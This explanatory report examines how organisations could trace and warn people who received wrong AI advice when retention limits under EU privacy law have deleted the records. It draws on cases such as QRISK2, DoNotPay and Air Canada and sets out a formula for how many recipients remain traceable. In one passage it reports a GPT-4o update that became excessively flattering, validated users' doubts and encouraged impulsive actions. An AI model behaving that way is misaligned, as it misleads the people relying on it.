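# Recalling wrong AI advice after the records have been deleted

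## What does it mean to recall AI advice?

An advice recall is an effort to find the people who got a wrong answer from an AI system and tell them it was wrong. Pharmacies, banks and city offices now offer the public chat assistants, and an assistant can give the same wrong answer to many people before anyone notices. The company can fix the assistant, but warning the people who already got the answer is harder because someone first has to identify them. European privacy law adds to the difficulty by pushing companies to collect little data about their users and to delete it early.

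In this invented example, a pharmacy chain's chat assistant answers customers' questions about medicines. For 90 days, it tells some customers that they can safely take two common medicines together, when the combination is dangerous. It holds 1,000,000 conversations in that time, and 2,000 of them, or one in 500, contain the wrong answer. The chain deletes its record of each conversation after 30 days.

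A customer who got the wrong answer on day 10 may still be taking both medicines on day 90, so even a late warning is worth sending. The 2,000 wrong answers may have gone to fewer than 2,000 people, since some customers may have asked twice. A customer may also have asked for his father, who is the one taking the medicines. "Recipient" here means the person who got the answer, whether or not that person acted on it.

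### Three things people call a recall

When a car maker recalls a car, it has to reach the owner, because the owner has the car. Nobody can send an answer back, and people now use "recall" for AI systems without implying that anyone will contact the people affected. The chain's managers could mean any of three things by the word.

Recalling AI advice could mean switching the assistant off or taking it back for repair. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, uses "recall" in this sense, for any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable its use. (A "withdrawal" stops a system that is still in the supply chain from going on the market.) The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it in its own work, here the pharmacy chain. The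 definition covers only systems "made available to deployers", and a customer typing a question at home is not a deployer because the Act excludes personal, non-professional use. The chain and its supplier could therefore complete a recall under the Act without any customer hearing about it, though some other rule might oblige them to tell customers.

They could also mean correcting what the assistant will say from now on. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a paper on system cards (documents that describe an AI system and its known hazards), describes an invented case close to the pharmacy's. Users of a public health chatbot find they can get dangerous medical advice from it by framing questions around celebrity wellness trends. Staff investigate after a spike in complaints and downvotes, and give the hazard its own reference number. The engineers then make a separate safety-checking model more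 sensitive to celebrity names in medical questions, and instruct the chatbot to defer to a doctor when wellness trends come up. Both changes affect only future answers and don't correct the bad advice people have already read.

Or they could mean going back to the people who already have the wrong answer, which is an advice recall. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) used language models to sort the reported responses in 6,893 entries from three public databases of AI incidents into 32 types. The types include restricting a feature, limiting access, paying compensation, and denying that anything went wrong, but none has a name that refers to telling past users. The nearest are "Risk Disclosure", "Incident Reporting" and "User Rights and Recourse", which might well cover a letter to affected customers. This is weak evidence about company practice,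 because each entry rests on a single news article and a quiet email to 2,000 customers rarely makes the news. But it does suggest that people who catalogue AI failures don't yet think of warning past users as a separate kind of response.

### The five steps

An advice recall has five steps, and each depends on the one before it.

1. Someone notices the error. This might be a pharmacist who hears a customer quote the assistant, a doctor who treats the reaction, or a tester who types in the question herself. Noticing takes no personal data, although a complaint tends to arrive with a name on it.
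2. The chain decides which outputs the error affected. Staff search the log, which is the record the system makes of its use: time, model version, question, answer, account. This is fiddlier than it sounds. A search for the two medicine names brings up correct answers along with wrong ones. Asking the assistant again doesn't settle which is which, because a system built on a language model can answer the same question differently on different days. Staff need the answer as the customer saw it. They don't need to know who the customer was, so they can do this work on a copy of the log without names.
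3. The chain links those outputs to people. This step cannot happen without personal data: an account, a phone number, a loyalty card, something that leads from the answer to the person who got it. It is also the step that deletion breaks. How many of the 2,000 the chain can still trace depends mostly on how soon it notices the error.
4. The chain reaches those people. A direct notice (a letter, email, call or message in the app) needs contact details that still work. If the chain cannot single people out, it can fall back on a broadcast notice, such as a poster by the till or a press release. A broadcast skips the third step and needs no personal data, but it also goes to everyone who never asked about the two medicines.
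5. The recipients act. In the pharmacy case that means speaking to a pharmacist or doctor before taking the next dose. They can do this without the chain holding anything on them. If the chain wants to phone the ones who haven't responded, however, it needs a list of who has.

The conflict with privacy is sharpest at the third step because of the legal definition of identification. In its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*, released for public consultation in July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, interprets identifying someone as distinguishing that person from others in a given context, so that it becomes possible to treat them differently. A direct notice does this, since the chain writes only to the people who received the wrong answer. Any record good enough to send that notice is therefore personal data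 for anyone who can use it that way. The chain may still be able to keep such a record, because the law allows companies to hold personal data for a legitimate reason. The dispute is about how much data they may hold and for how long.

### What the privacy terms mean

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. If a customer's question about two medicines is stored with her loyalty-card number, it is personal data. Because the question suggests which illnesses she has, it also belongs to a category of data to which the GDPR gives stricter protection.

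Data minimisation is the rule that personal data must be "adequate, relevant, and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose. Ireland's Data Protection Commission adds in its *Principles of Data Protection* that an organisation should process personal data only if it could not reasonably achieve the purpose by other means. To say whether two medicines can be taken together, the assistant needs the names of the medicines but not the customer's home address, so the chain should not ask for the address in the chat.

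Whether the chain needs to keep a phone number with each answer depends on its purpose. The number is unnecessary if the chain only aims to answer questions, but starts to look necessary if it also aims to warn people about dangerous answers. Under the Irish test, the chain would still have to hold less data if it could warn people with less, so stating a safety purpose doesn't by itself justify keeping everything.

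The matching rule about time, storage limitation, lets an organisation keep data in a form that identifies people for no longer than its purpose requires. The GDPR doesn't set a number of days, as the Data Protection Commission's *How long should personal data be held* points out, and organisations must also check whether other laws set periods for them. The chain in the example chose 30 days because it decided that after a month it no longer needs a conversation to deal with follow-up questions. The rule restricts identification, so the chain may keep information from the conversations for years if that information no longer identifies anyone.

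There are two ways of loosening the tie between a record and a person, and they have very different consequences for a recall.

Pseudonymised data identifies a person only when combined with information that the organisation keeps separately. Suppose the chain replaces each customer's name in the log with a code, and keeps the list matching codes to customers in another system that few employees can open. An analyst can then find the wrong answers without learning who got them, and pass the codes to a colleague who opens the list and writes the letters. According to the EDPB's *Guidelines 01/2025 on Pseudonymisation* (2025), this lowers the risk during processing and in the event of unauthorised access. The data is still personal data, because Recital 26 of the GDPR (as published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) treats it as information on an identifiable person.

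The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, which does not relate to any identifiable person. An example would be a monthly count of how many customers asked about each medicine. The count could help the chain spot a problem or decide how widely to advertise a warning, but nobody can turn it back into a list of customers.

Removing the names from a chat log does not usually make it anonymous. In the EDPB's example, many people on a street are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person in a suit is walking a dog, and that combination singles him out. Under the EDPB's draft, a dataset counts as anonymous if it contains no unique combination of details about one person, nobody can link it to other data on the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from it. A dataset that fails any of these tests needs a closer look, and the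 chance of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero.

Pharmacy conversations would often do badly on this test because customers describe their circumstances. A customer might write that she is 71, had a hip replacement in March, looks after a husband with Parkinson's and lives above the bakery. If that text leaked, a neighbour would recognise her, but the pharmacy chain could not send her a letter without a name or number. A company that strips the names from its logs and keeps the text can therefore end up with records that still expose people but can't be used to warn them.

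### Who holds which part of the record

The pharmacy chain probably did not build its assistant, so suppose it rents one from a software company. The company is then the provider and the chain is the deployer. The company stores the conversations, each with its time, model version and a random session code. The chain stores the customer accounts and a table matching accounts to session codes. The company can identify the 2,000 wrong answers but not who received them, and the chain may have no record of what the assistant told each customer.

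An advice recall needs both the conversations and the table of session codes, so the shorter retention period limits how far back it can go. If the company kept conversations for a year but the chain deleted its table after 30 days, the other eleven months of conversations would not help find anyone. The contract between the two firms matters as much as either one's privacy policy.

The company's half of the records may still be personal data even though the names are stored elsewhere. According to the EDPB, the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another, so the answer depends on the company's role. The draft gives the example of a retailer that sends customer records to an agency for analysis. The agency works on the retailer's behalf, so the records are personal data for both. When a hospital passes patient records without names to a research institute that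 decides for itself what to do with them, the records' status for the institute depends on whether it could identify the patients. A software company that stores conversations purely on the chain's instructions resembles the agency, and the GDPR binds it even if it only ever sees session codes. If it also used the conversations for its own projects, their status for that use would depend on whether the company itself could identify customers.

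The EDPB treats a person as identifiable even when the information needed to identify them is split between organisations, provided those organisations are reasonably likely to combine it. A standing agreement to match session codes to customers after a dangerous error would be strong evidence that they are. A provider that signed one would struggle to keep calling its conversations anonymous, so some may prefer not to sign.

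These definitions could still change. The consultation on the EDPB's draft closed on 30 October 2026. The European Commission also proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR's definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily count as personal just because someone could use it to identify an individual. The member states rejected that change in their negotiating position of October 2026 and proposed wording on pseudonymisation instead, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position at that point. If the Commission's version survives, a provider holding only session codes would have a better argument that the GDPR does not apply to its half of the record.

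## Have people been told when AI or software advice turned out wrong?

Some people have been warned individually, but the well-documented cases come from medical software and social networks. England's health service traced patients after a calculator gave their doctors wrong scores, and a US regulator ordered a company to email past subscribers to its "AI lawyer". When chatbots gave wrong answers, the known responses have mostly been to fix the chatbot or pay a customer who complained.

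### A heart-risk calculator with a seven-year fault

QRISK2 is a formula that estimates a patient's chance of having a heart attack or stroke in the next ten years. GPs (family doctors) in England use the score to help decide whether to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. The software company TPP had built the formula into SystmOne, the patient record system used by about 2,600 practices. In April 2016 TPP discovered that its version was wrong. Some clinical codes were missing and others had been converted incorrectly from one coding system to another, according to Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016). Scores were sound when doctors typed in the patient's details by hand, but could be wrong when the calculator took them from the record. The fault went back to 2009, and TPP estimated that it affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, or around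 100 in each practice.

The health service had nearly everything it needed for an advice recall. The old scores were still in patients' records, so TPP could run the repaired calculator on the same patients and compare the results. NHS England, which oversees the health service, then told GPs which patients to deal with first, in a letter that the doctors' magazine Pulse published as *In full*. The first priority was patients not on statins whose score had risen from under 20% to 20% or more. People on statins whose score had dropped from 10% or above to below 10% were a lower priority, though they might be taking a drug they didn't need.

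TPP calculated the new scores from current data, so they did not show how wrong the old ones had been. An increase might reflect the repair or just a patient getting older. Statins had already lowered the cholesterol of patients taking them, and nobody could work out what those patients' scores would have been without the drug. NHS England advised GPs to admit this and let patients choose between staying on the drug and trying a period without it. An AI company could end up in the same position, able to tell people that an old answer was unreliable but not what the right one would have been.

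Patients also change doctors. TPP contacted the practices on its own system on 9 June 2016, and the health service's data body, NHS Digital, contacted other practices on 16 and 29 June about patients who had since moved to them, according to NHS England's *Enhanced service specification* (2017). The new practice was to get each patient's NHS number, old score and new score. NHS England described these as the minimum needed for tracing, so the health service could trace people without using their full medical histories.

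It is less clear how many patients were told. NHS England's letter called for GPs to tell every patient whose score had been wrong by a clinically significant amount, though some could be told at their next routine visit. The medicines regulator, the MHRA (2016), first told the public that GPs would contact patients if further action was necessary, but later announced that GPs would contact patients who had had incorrect scores. TPP expected GPs to do most of the work at their desks and see only a "handful" of patients.

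In February 2017, more than eight months after the lists went out, NHS England began offering practices £6.50 per affected patient to review the record and tell the patient the resulting plan. TPP provided the money, which would have come to about £1.7 million if every practice had claimed for every patient. Practices that took part had to declare how many patients they had reviewed and how many needed a consultation. Taking part was optional, so even a complete set of declarations might not cover every affected patient.

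A warning can also cause harm. One man who used the tool told Pulse that patients who heard it was faulty might stop taking their statins. The MHRA advised patients to keep taking their medicines and raise any questions at their next appointment. Any warning about medical advice needs similar guidance, because a person who learns that one answer was wrong may stop following good advice too.

### Breast-screening letters that went to too many women

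In 2018 England's health service warned the wrong people even though it had the names and addresses it needed. That January, officials at Public Health England, the agency that advised on screening, decided that a computer fault had stopped some women around the age of 70 from getting their last invitation to breast screening. On 2 May the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, told Parliament that an estimated 450,000 women had missed this invitation since 2009.

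The agency sent the letters quickly. By 18 May it had contacted 195,565 women registered with a GP in England, according to the government-commissioned Independent Breast Screening Review (2018). By 1 June it had also written to the women known to have moved to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland. Women under 72 automatically got a new screening invitation, while older women could ring a helpline to ask for one.

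The 450,000 had been the highest possible figure, and it included women who had moved or died. The government revised it to 174,000 in June and later to 122,000, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of health screening* (2019). (The reviewers give the June figure as 195,565 in one chapter and 174,000 in another.) The reviewers checked the records of the women the agency had contacted and found that only around 5,000 had missed an invitation they should have had. On that count, the agency wrote to about 39 women for every one who had missed an invitation.

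Public Health England had used the wrong definition of an error. It measured the programme against a 2013 document under which screening continued until a woman's 71st birthday. The local screening units had generally worked by calendar year, and most of the women in question had already had their final screening three years earlier, as the system intended. Treating the 2013 document as official policy would give far more than 5,000 missed invitations. The reviewers thought its wording was a drafting error, and that applying it to women who were due for screening before 2013 made no sense.

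Some of the women were badly frightened. The reviewers had a survey sent to about 122,000 women and got 2,496 replies. A fifth of those who replied were not concerned, but a substantial number felt let down, anxious or angry. Most said the episode had not damaged their trust in the programme, and 70% thought the information was well communicated. Only 2% replied, so the survey is a poor guide to how common these feelings were.

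The pharmacy chain would make the same mistake if it wrote to everyone who had asked about the two medicines without first checking the stored answers.

Affected people are easier to identify when the error is an unsent letter. The National Audit Office reported that the cervical screening programme failed to send invitations to 43,220 women and results to another 4,508 in the first half of 2018, and that 182 of these women needed follow-up treatment.

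A coding error in SystmOne, the same GP software, meant that about 150,000 patients' requests to limit the use of their data never reached NHS Digital. The health service undertook to write to each patient and informed the privacy regulator, although the error had not affected their care and they had received no wrong advice. The case suggests that the health service will send letters on this scale over a breach of patients' privacy choices, using the contact details it holds on them.

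### The emails to DoNotPay subscribers

DoNotPay sold an online subscription, promoted as "the world's first robot lawyer", that generated legal demand letters and small claims court documents, among other things. In September 2024 the US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), charged that the company had neither tested whether the service worked as well as a human lawyer nor hired lawyers to check its legal features. The FTC (2025) finalised a settlement under which DoNotPay paid $193,000 and had to notify past customers.

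The FTC's *Decision and Order* required DoNotPay to identify everyone who became a subscriber between 1 January 2021 and 31 December 2023, and to email them within 180 days. If it found more of these subscribers within a year of the order, it had 30 days to email them. After a year it had to report, under penalty of perjury, how many customers it had identified.

The order required DoNotPay to notify only the customers whose contact details it still had. The company did not have to advertise to reach the others. Who received notice therefore depended on how long DoNotPay had chosen to keep those details.

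The FTC also wrote the email. In it, DoNotPay tells customers that the FTC considers some of the company's advertising false or unsupported, and that the company has stopped claiming to work like a human lawyer. A customer who had sent her landlord a demand letter that the service drafted in 2022 would learn that the FTC objected to the advertising, but not whether her letter had cited the right law or whether she should do anything about it. In replies to public comments on the settlement, the FTC (2025) described the emails as telling subscribers about the limitations of the service's law-related features, which overstates what they say.

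The company sent this notice to a list of its customers, so it needed to know who had subscribed but never had to look at what the software had told any of them. The FTC also uses customer lists for refunds. It says that when it can get a reliable list from a company, it pays customers directly, as it did in 26 cases in 2024.

Two privacy and AI policy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the FTC to add data minimisation to the order. The FTC declined, saying the existing terms fitted the allegations. It did not discuss how such a rule would work alongside a duty to find three years' worth of past customers. The order could include both only if it specified which contact details the company must keep for the notice and when it must delete them.

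### What companies did after their chatbots got it wrong

Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused his claim. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In February 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ruled against the airline, according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026).

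Moffatt had a record of the answer because he had kept a screenshot. Before the case reached the tribunal, an Air Canada employee admitted to him that the chatbot's words were misleading and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. An update would correct only future answers, but anyone else who had asked about bereavement fares in the meantime had as much reason as Moffatt to hear about the error. An airline is also unusually well placed to find such people, since it could look for customers who had travelled on a full fare and then asked for the discount.

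New York City's MyCity chatbot, which was meant to help business owners follow the city's rules, made errors that could have led them to break the law. Reporters at The Markup found in March 2024 that it told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and landlords that they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened the disclaimer on its page, but a restaurant owner who had asked about tips a month earlier would have had no reason to go back and read it. In early 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, moved to scrap the chatbot.

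Google took a narrower approach in January 2026. After the Guardian reported that Google's AI-written search summaries contained misleading health information, the company stopped showing them for some questions, including ones about the normal range for liver blood tests. Anyone who searched again would no longer see the bad answer, but someone who had already read that their liver results were normal might have been reassured and not searched again.

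OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began reversing it three days later because the model had become excessively flattering. OpenAI said the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The remedies OpenAI announced concerned how it trains and tests its models and how much control users have over them.

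A recall would have been hard to design even if OpenAI had wanted one, because there was no single false statement to search for and much of the damage came from the model's tone. If the model told a man that his plan to quit his job was brilliant, whether that answer was wrong depends on the plan. OpenAI could have shown a short message in the app to everyone who had used the model on those days, without reading any conversations. That would have been closer to the DoNotPay email than to a proper advice recall, but it would have reached people while they still remembered what they had asked.

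The newest and plainest case is that of Inland Fireworks, a company in rural New South Wales that wanted to challenge the state workplace safety regulator's seizure of fireworks worth 80,000 Australian dollars. It asked ChatGPT how to file the application, and ChatGPT gave it an email address that did not exist. The company sent the application there on 3 December, apparently in 2025, a day before the deadline, and got no message that delivery had failed. The state's Industrial Relations Commission refused to accept the application late, so the fireworks will be destroyed at an estimated cost of more than $100,000, according to Bureau of AI's *ChatGPT gave Inland Fireworks a wrong email address* (2026), an entry in an online register of AI incidents.

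A warning would have helped Inland Fireworks only if it had arrived within about a day. Quite possibly nobody else was given the same made-up email address, because a chatbot can invent a different one each time. If so, OpenAI would have had no reason to look for it until Inland Fireworks complained. The QRISK2 fault, by contrast, was a single software mistake that produced a whole group of wrong scores, and TPP could list them.

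Other cases have come to light in much the same way. So (2026), in *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*, reported that ChatGPT treated a dispute between company directors as a matter of employment law. The case ended with an Australian court ordering the directors to sell the firm. Information Age's *AI advice leaves worker $1,230 poorer* (2026) describes another Australian who lost that amount after faulty AI guidance on a hopeless legal claim. David Rosenthal, a Washington man, alleges in a lawsuit that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, told him how much to take and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He says he ended up in hospital (CBS News, *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*).

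These disputes became public because they reached a court or tribunal. They are a skewed sample, since people who never find out that the advice they took was bad don't sue over it. They do show that evidence of a wrong answer currently tends to come from the recipient.

### Social networks that wrote to their users

Twitter and Facebook faced a similar problem before chatbots were common, when they removed false posts that millions of people had already read.

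In January 2018, while Congress was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election, Twitter announced that it would email 677,775 people in the United States. They had followed accounts linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda operation, or had liked or retweeted those accounts' posts during the election period. By the end of the month Twitter had raised the figure to about 1.4 million. It did not email people who had only read the posts, who were probably a much larger group.

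Twitter could do this because it had a record of who followed and liked what, but the record had gaps. In October 2017 Politico reported, citing current and former government cybersecurity officials, that Twitter had deleted posts and user data of potentially irreplaceable value to investigators. Under its privacy rules, Twitter deleted its own copy of any post that a user deleted. The rule is sensible for people who regret something they posted, but it also let propagandists remove evidence of their activity. Emails based on the remaining data may have missed some of the people who had interacted with the deleted material.

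In April 2020 Facebook began showing a message to people who had liked, commented on or reacted to harmful COVID-19 misinformation that it had since removed. The message pointed them to a World Health Organization page on myths about the virus but didn't identify the post, so a reader could easily have taken it for general health information. By that December, Facebook was instead telling people that it had removed a post they had interacted with, and why. This notice was more useful, but it required Facebook to keep some link between each user and the removed post, a more sensitive record than the first notice needed.

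### Does a late correction change what people believe?

Experiments suggest that correcting people afterwards works, at least when they read the correction. In *Timing Matters When Correcting Fake News*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed true and false headlines to 2,683 people. Some saw a label reading "true" or "false" before each headline, some alongside it and some just after it, while a control group saw no labels. A week later, everyone judged the accuracy of the same headlines. Labels shown afterwards reduced mistaken judgements by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for labels shown alongside and 5.7% for labels shown before.

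That is good news for recalls, which can only come afterwards. But people in this experiment were corrected moments after reading a headline, while a pharmacy customer might hear two months after the chat. The experiment also showed that the effect of a correction lasted a week, but not how well a correction works when it arrives late.

In *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) tested 22 fact-checks in experiments in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. Reading a fact-check lowered belief in the false claim by 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later. However, Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that misinformation still had a small influence on people's thinking after a correction.

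None of this research is very close to the pharmacy case. The participants had no money or health at stake in the claims, and the researchers made sure they saw the correction. A real recipient may delete the email unopened, or may have asked for the advice because she wanted to hear it. But she has a much stronger reason to pay attention to a warning about her own medicines than a volunteer has to remember a label on a headline. Once someone reads it, a specific, personal warning would probably work better than the experiments suggest, though that is a guess.

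Correcting a belief is also only useful if the person can still act on it. Inland Fireworks eventually learned that the address was wrong, but by then the information was no longer useful.

### What decided whether people heard

Every organisation that sent individual notices had records linking people to the error, or at least to the service, that it kept for some other reason. GP practices hold scores to treat patients, DoNotPay had email addresses because it sold subscriptions, and Twitter and Facebook stored likes because likes are part of how the sites work. A chatbot operator that deletes conversations after 30 days may have no such record. That is a reason to create one deliberately, but a privacy regulator could then more easily question why it exists.

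The notices depended on a decision or a legal order as well as on records. The DoNotPay emails are the only notices in this group that a company sent under a legal order, which settled a complaint about advertising. Ministers and health officials decided on the breast-screening letters, and NHS England pushed the QRISK2 reviews. Twitter and Facebook chose to notify users while politicians and the press were criticizing them over election interference and the pandemic.

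So the will to tell people mattered, and so did who was at fault. NHS England had not built the faulty calculator, so it could tell thousands of practices to contact patients without admitting a mistake of its own. It also got TPP to pay. When a company's own chatbot gives bad advice, the people who would have to approve an email telling customers would also have to deal with the refund claims. Air Canada fought a grieving customer over one discounted ticket, and the same managers seem unlikely to volunteer to look for other customers it had misled.

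## How many recipients can still be traced when an error is found?

In the pharmacy example, the chain could reach about 342 of the 2,000 people who got the wrong answer, even if its managers wanted to warn all of them. For most of the others, the chain has already deleted the conversation. Some customers used the assistant without an account, staff will fail to recognise some of the wrong answers, and some phone numbers and email addresses no longer work. The percentages behind that total are invented, but the method works for any service that uses its own figures. The total depends most on how long the company keeps its conversations.

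### What the AI companies keep

The big consumer chatbots keep ordinary conversations for much longer than the pharmacy chain does. ChatGPT keeps saved chats until the user deletes them, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, and so does Anthropic's Claude. Google deletes Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no limit, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Microsoft keeps Copilot conversations for 18 months by default. If one of these companies discovered a three-month-old error, it would still have nearly every ordinary chat by a signed-in user.

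The users who can't be traced are those who took steps to protect their privacy. When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, and Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same period. OpenAI may keep a copy of a "temporary chat", which doesn't appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days. Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours, as it does the chats of anyone who has switched off the setting that saves their activity. If someone uses Gemini without signing in, Google still processes details such as the IP address but doesn't tie the conversation to a Google account. People with embarrassing medical questions seem more likely than most to choose one of these options, so the users who can't be traced are probably those for whom a warning would matter most.

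Some of the longest-kept copies can't be used to send warnings. Google keeps human-reviewed chats for up to three years, but disconnects them from the user's account. Anthropic may keep a Claude user's chats for up to five years in de-identified form if she lets it train on them.

Anthropic also keeps chats for up to two years if its automated systems flag them as breaking its usage policy. A chat seeking help with fraud can therefore stay on record for two years, while a chat about two medicines is gone within 30 days if the user deletes it. These rules, which the companies wrote to catch misuse, have much less to do with bad advice.

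A pharmacy chain would more likely build its assistant on an API, which lets a company's own software send questions to a model. Providers usually keep API data for 30 days. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may contain both questions and answers, for up to 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions such as policy enforcement and legal duties.

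Apart from the abuse log, the records OpenAI keeps depend on which part of its interface a developer uses. Responses stores each response for at least 30 days by default. Conversations keeps everything until the developer deletes it. Chat Completions, which is older, stores almost nothing beyond the abuse log. A programmer might choose one for convenience and, without thinking about recalls, determine how far back the company can look. The chain or its software supplier can also keep its own copy for longer, if the law allows it.

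Some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the AI company doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them. OpenAI grants these agreements only to customers it approves, and customers using OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud also need approval, according to Microsoft Learn. In a recall, only the customer's own records can then help trace who received the wrong advice.

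In 2026 the AI companies started to pull back from zero retention because they worried about attackers who spread their work over many requests that each look harmless, not because of wrong answers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced a 30-day retention period for its most capable models from 9 June, including customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

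In August OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) offered an alternative in which conversations stay on computers the customer controls, and automated checks send OpenAI only a limited signal when they detect a risk. In September Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar scheme, which lets customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts. Until that scheme is ready, eligible customers can use some of the newest models with zero retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

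These arrangements could incidentally make recalls easier, because the chain would hold both the conversations and the customer accounts and wouldn't have to ask another company for half of the record. But the automated checks look for things like cyberattacks and stolen passwords, so someone would still have to search the data for bad advice about medicines. The chain would also need a legal basis for using the data that way.

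Some medical note-taking tools record a consultation, draft the doctor's note, and delete the audio once the note is finished. The clinic still knows which patient each note belongs to, but it can no longer check whether the tool wrote "no chest pain" when the patient had reported chest pain. If the tool had been making that mistake for a month, the clinic might have to contact every patient from that month.

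### When a court stopped OpenAI deleting chats

A company can suspend its deletion schedule if it has to. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would normally have deleted, because the New York Times and other plaintiffs suing the company wanted them as possible evidence. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and most API customers, including chats that users had deleted themselves. It did not cover the Enterprise and Edu versions, nor did it cover customers with zero retention, whose conversations OpenAI had never stored.

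OpenAI fought the order, calling it an overreach that conflicted with its promises to users. Its duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. It still held a limited set of data dating from April to September 2025, but no longer had to keep any conversations from the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

The remaining data may include conversations from the days in late April 2025 when GPT-4o was flattering its users. OpenAI says only a small legal and security team can access the data, and only to meet legal obligations. That presumably rules out using it for a voluntary warning, though a warning required by law might be allowed.

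The order also shows why a company might prefer to have no archive. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) describes a common failure in which a company logs everything for debugging, never deletes it, and then finds in a lawsuit that it has created evidence it must hand over. A record that lets the pharmacy chain warn 2,000 customers could also help those customers sue it. Users have their own reasons to object to an archive, since people who deleted chats about an illness in 2025 had been told the chats would be gone in 30 days.

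### How quickly the records run out

The share of wrong answers still on record depends on how long the error was live (T days), how long after the first wrong answer the company found it (D days), and how long the company keeps records. D is at least as large as T. The two are equal if someone finds and fixes the error on the same day, and D is larger if, say, a routine model update removes the error before anyone notices it.

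If records last R days, the oldest one left on the day of discovery is R days old, so it dates from day D − R. The surviving wrong answers are those from day D − R up to day T, when the error ended. That is a stretch of T − (D − R) days. If the wrong answers came at a steady rate, the share still on record is:

**(T + R − D) / T**

A result below 0 counts as 0, and a result above 1 counts as 1.

In the pharmacy example, the error is live for 90 days, the chain finds it on day 90, and the chain keeps records for 30 days. The share of wrong answers still on record is (90 + 30 − 90) / 90, or one third, which is about 667 of the 2,000. If the chain finds the error 30 days later, none are still on record. To have every wrong answer on record when it finds the error, the chain must keep records for at least as long as the error takes to find (R ≥ D).

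Here is how many of the 2,000 wrong answers would remain on record for different retention periods:

| Day the chain finds the error | Records last 30 days | Records last 90 days | Records last 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 90 | 667 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Day 100 | 444 | 1,778 | 2,000 |
| Day 120 | 0 | 1,333 | 2,000 |
| Day 180 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |

Finding an error sooner helps as much as keeping records longer, and it doesn't require storing more data about customers. If the chain keeps records for 30 days, it loses the records of about 22 wrong answers for each day it delays. These losses continue after the discovery until someone switches off automatic deletion, so the chain should do that first.

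In practice, errors aren't spread evenly over time. If more customers use the assistant each month, recent answers make up a larger part of the total, and a larger share of recipients can be traced than the formula predicts. The share will be smaller if most of the questions came early, perhaps after an advertising campaign. Where two companies hold different parts of the record, R is the shorter of their two retention periods.

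Once a fault has lasted longer than records are kept, the share of recipients who can be traced shrinks as the fault continues. OpenAI began reversing the flattering GPT-4o update after three days, so even 30-day records would have covered everyone who used it. The fault in the QRISK2 heart-risk calculator had lasted about seven years when TPP found it. If doctors' computers had deleted the scores after 30 days, the health service would have had scores for only about 1% of the patients, or roughly 3,000 out of 270,000.

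### From records to people

The chain can't always reach the person who got a stored answer. Suppose that each wrong answer went to a different customer, 60% of customers were signed in to an account, staff correctly recognise 95% of the wrong answers, and 90% of the contact details still work. Of the 667 answers on record, 400 went to signed-in customers, staff recognise 380 of those, and 342 people get the message, which is 17% of the original 2,000.

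If the chain had kept every conversation, the other losses would still leave 1,026 people it could reach, just over half the recipients and three times the current 342. Getting everyone to sign in would bring the next biggest gain, which on its own would raise the 342 to 570. It would also reduce privacy, because customers who now ask anonymously would have to identify themselves.

These losses may not be independent. Customers with accounts might be regulars who keep their details up to date, in which case the 90% is too low for them. Or they might have signed up years ago for a discount and not looked at the account since, in which case it is too high. A company could easily test this before it needs to send a warning by checking how many of its ordinary service emails bounce.

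### Finding the wrong answers

A drug maker can trace a faulty batch of tablets by the batch number on the packets. The chain's assistant writes a new reply each time, so its wrong answers have no such number. One customer might read that the medicines are "fine together", and another that there is "no known interaction". The chain has to identify the wrong answers from whatever else it recorded.

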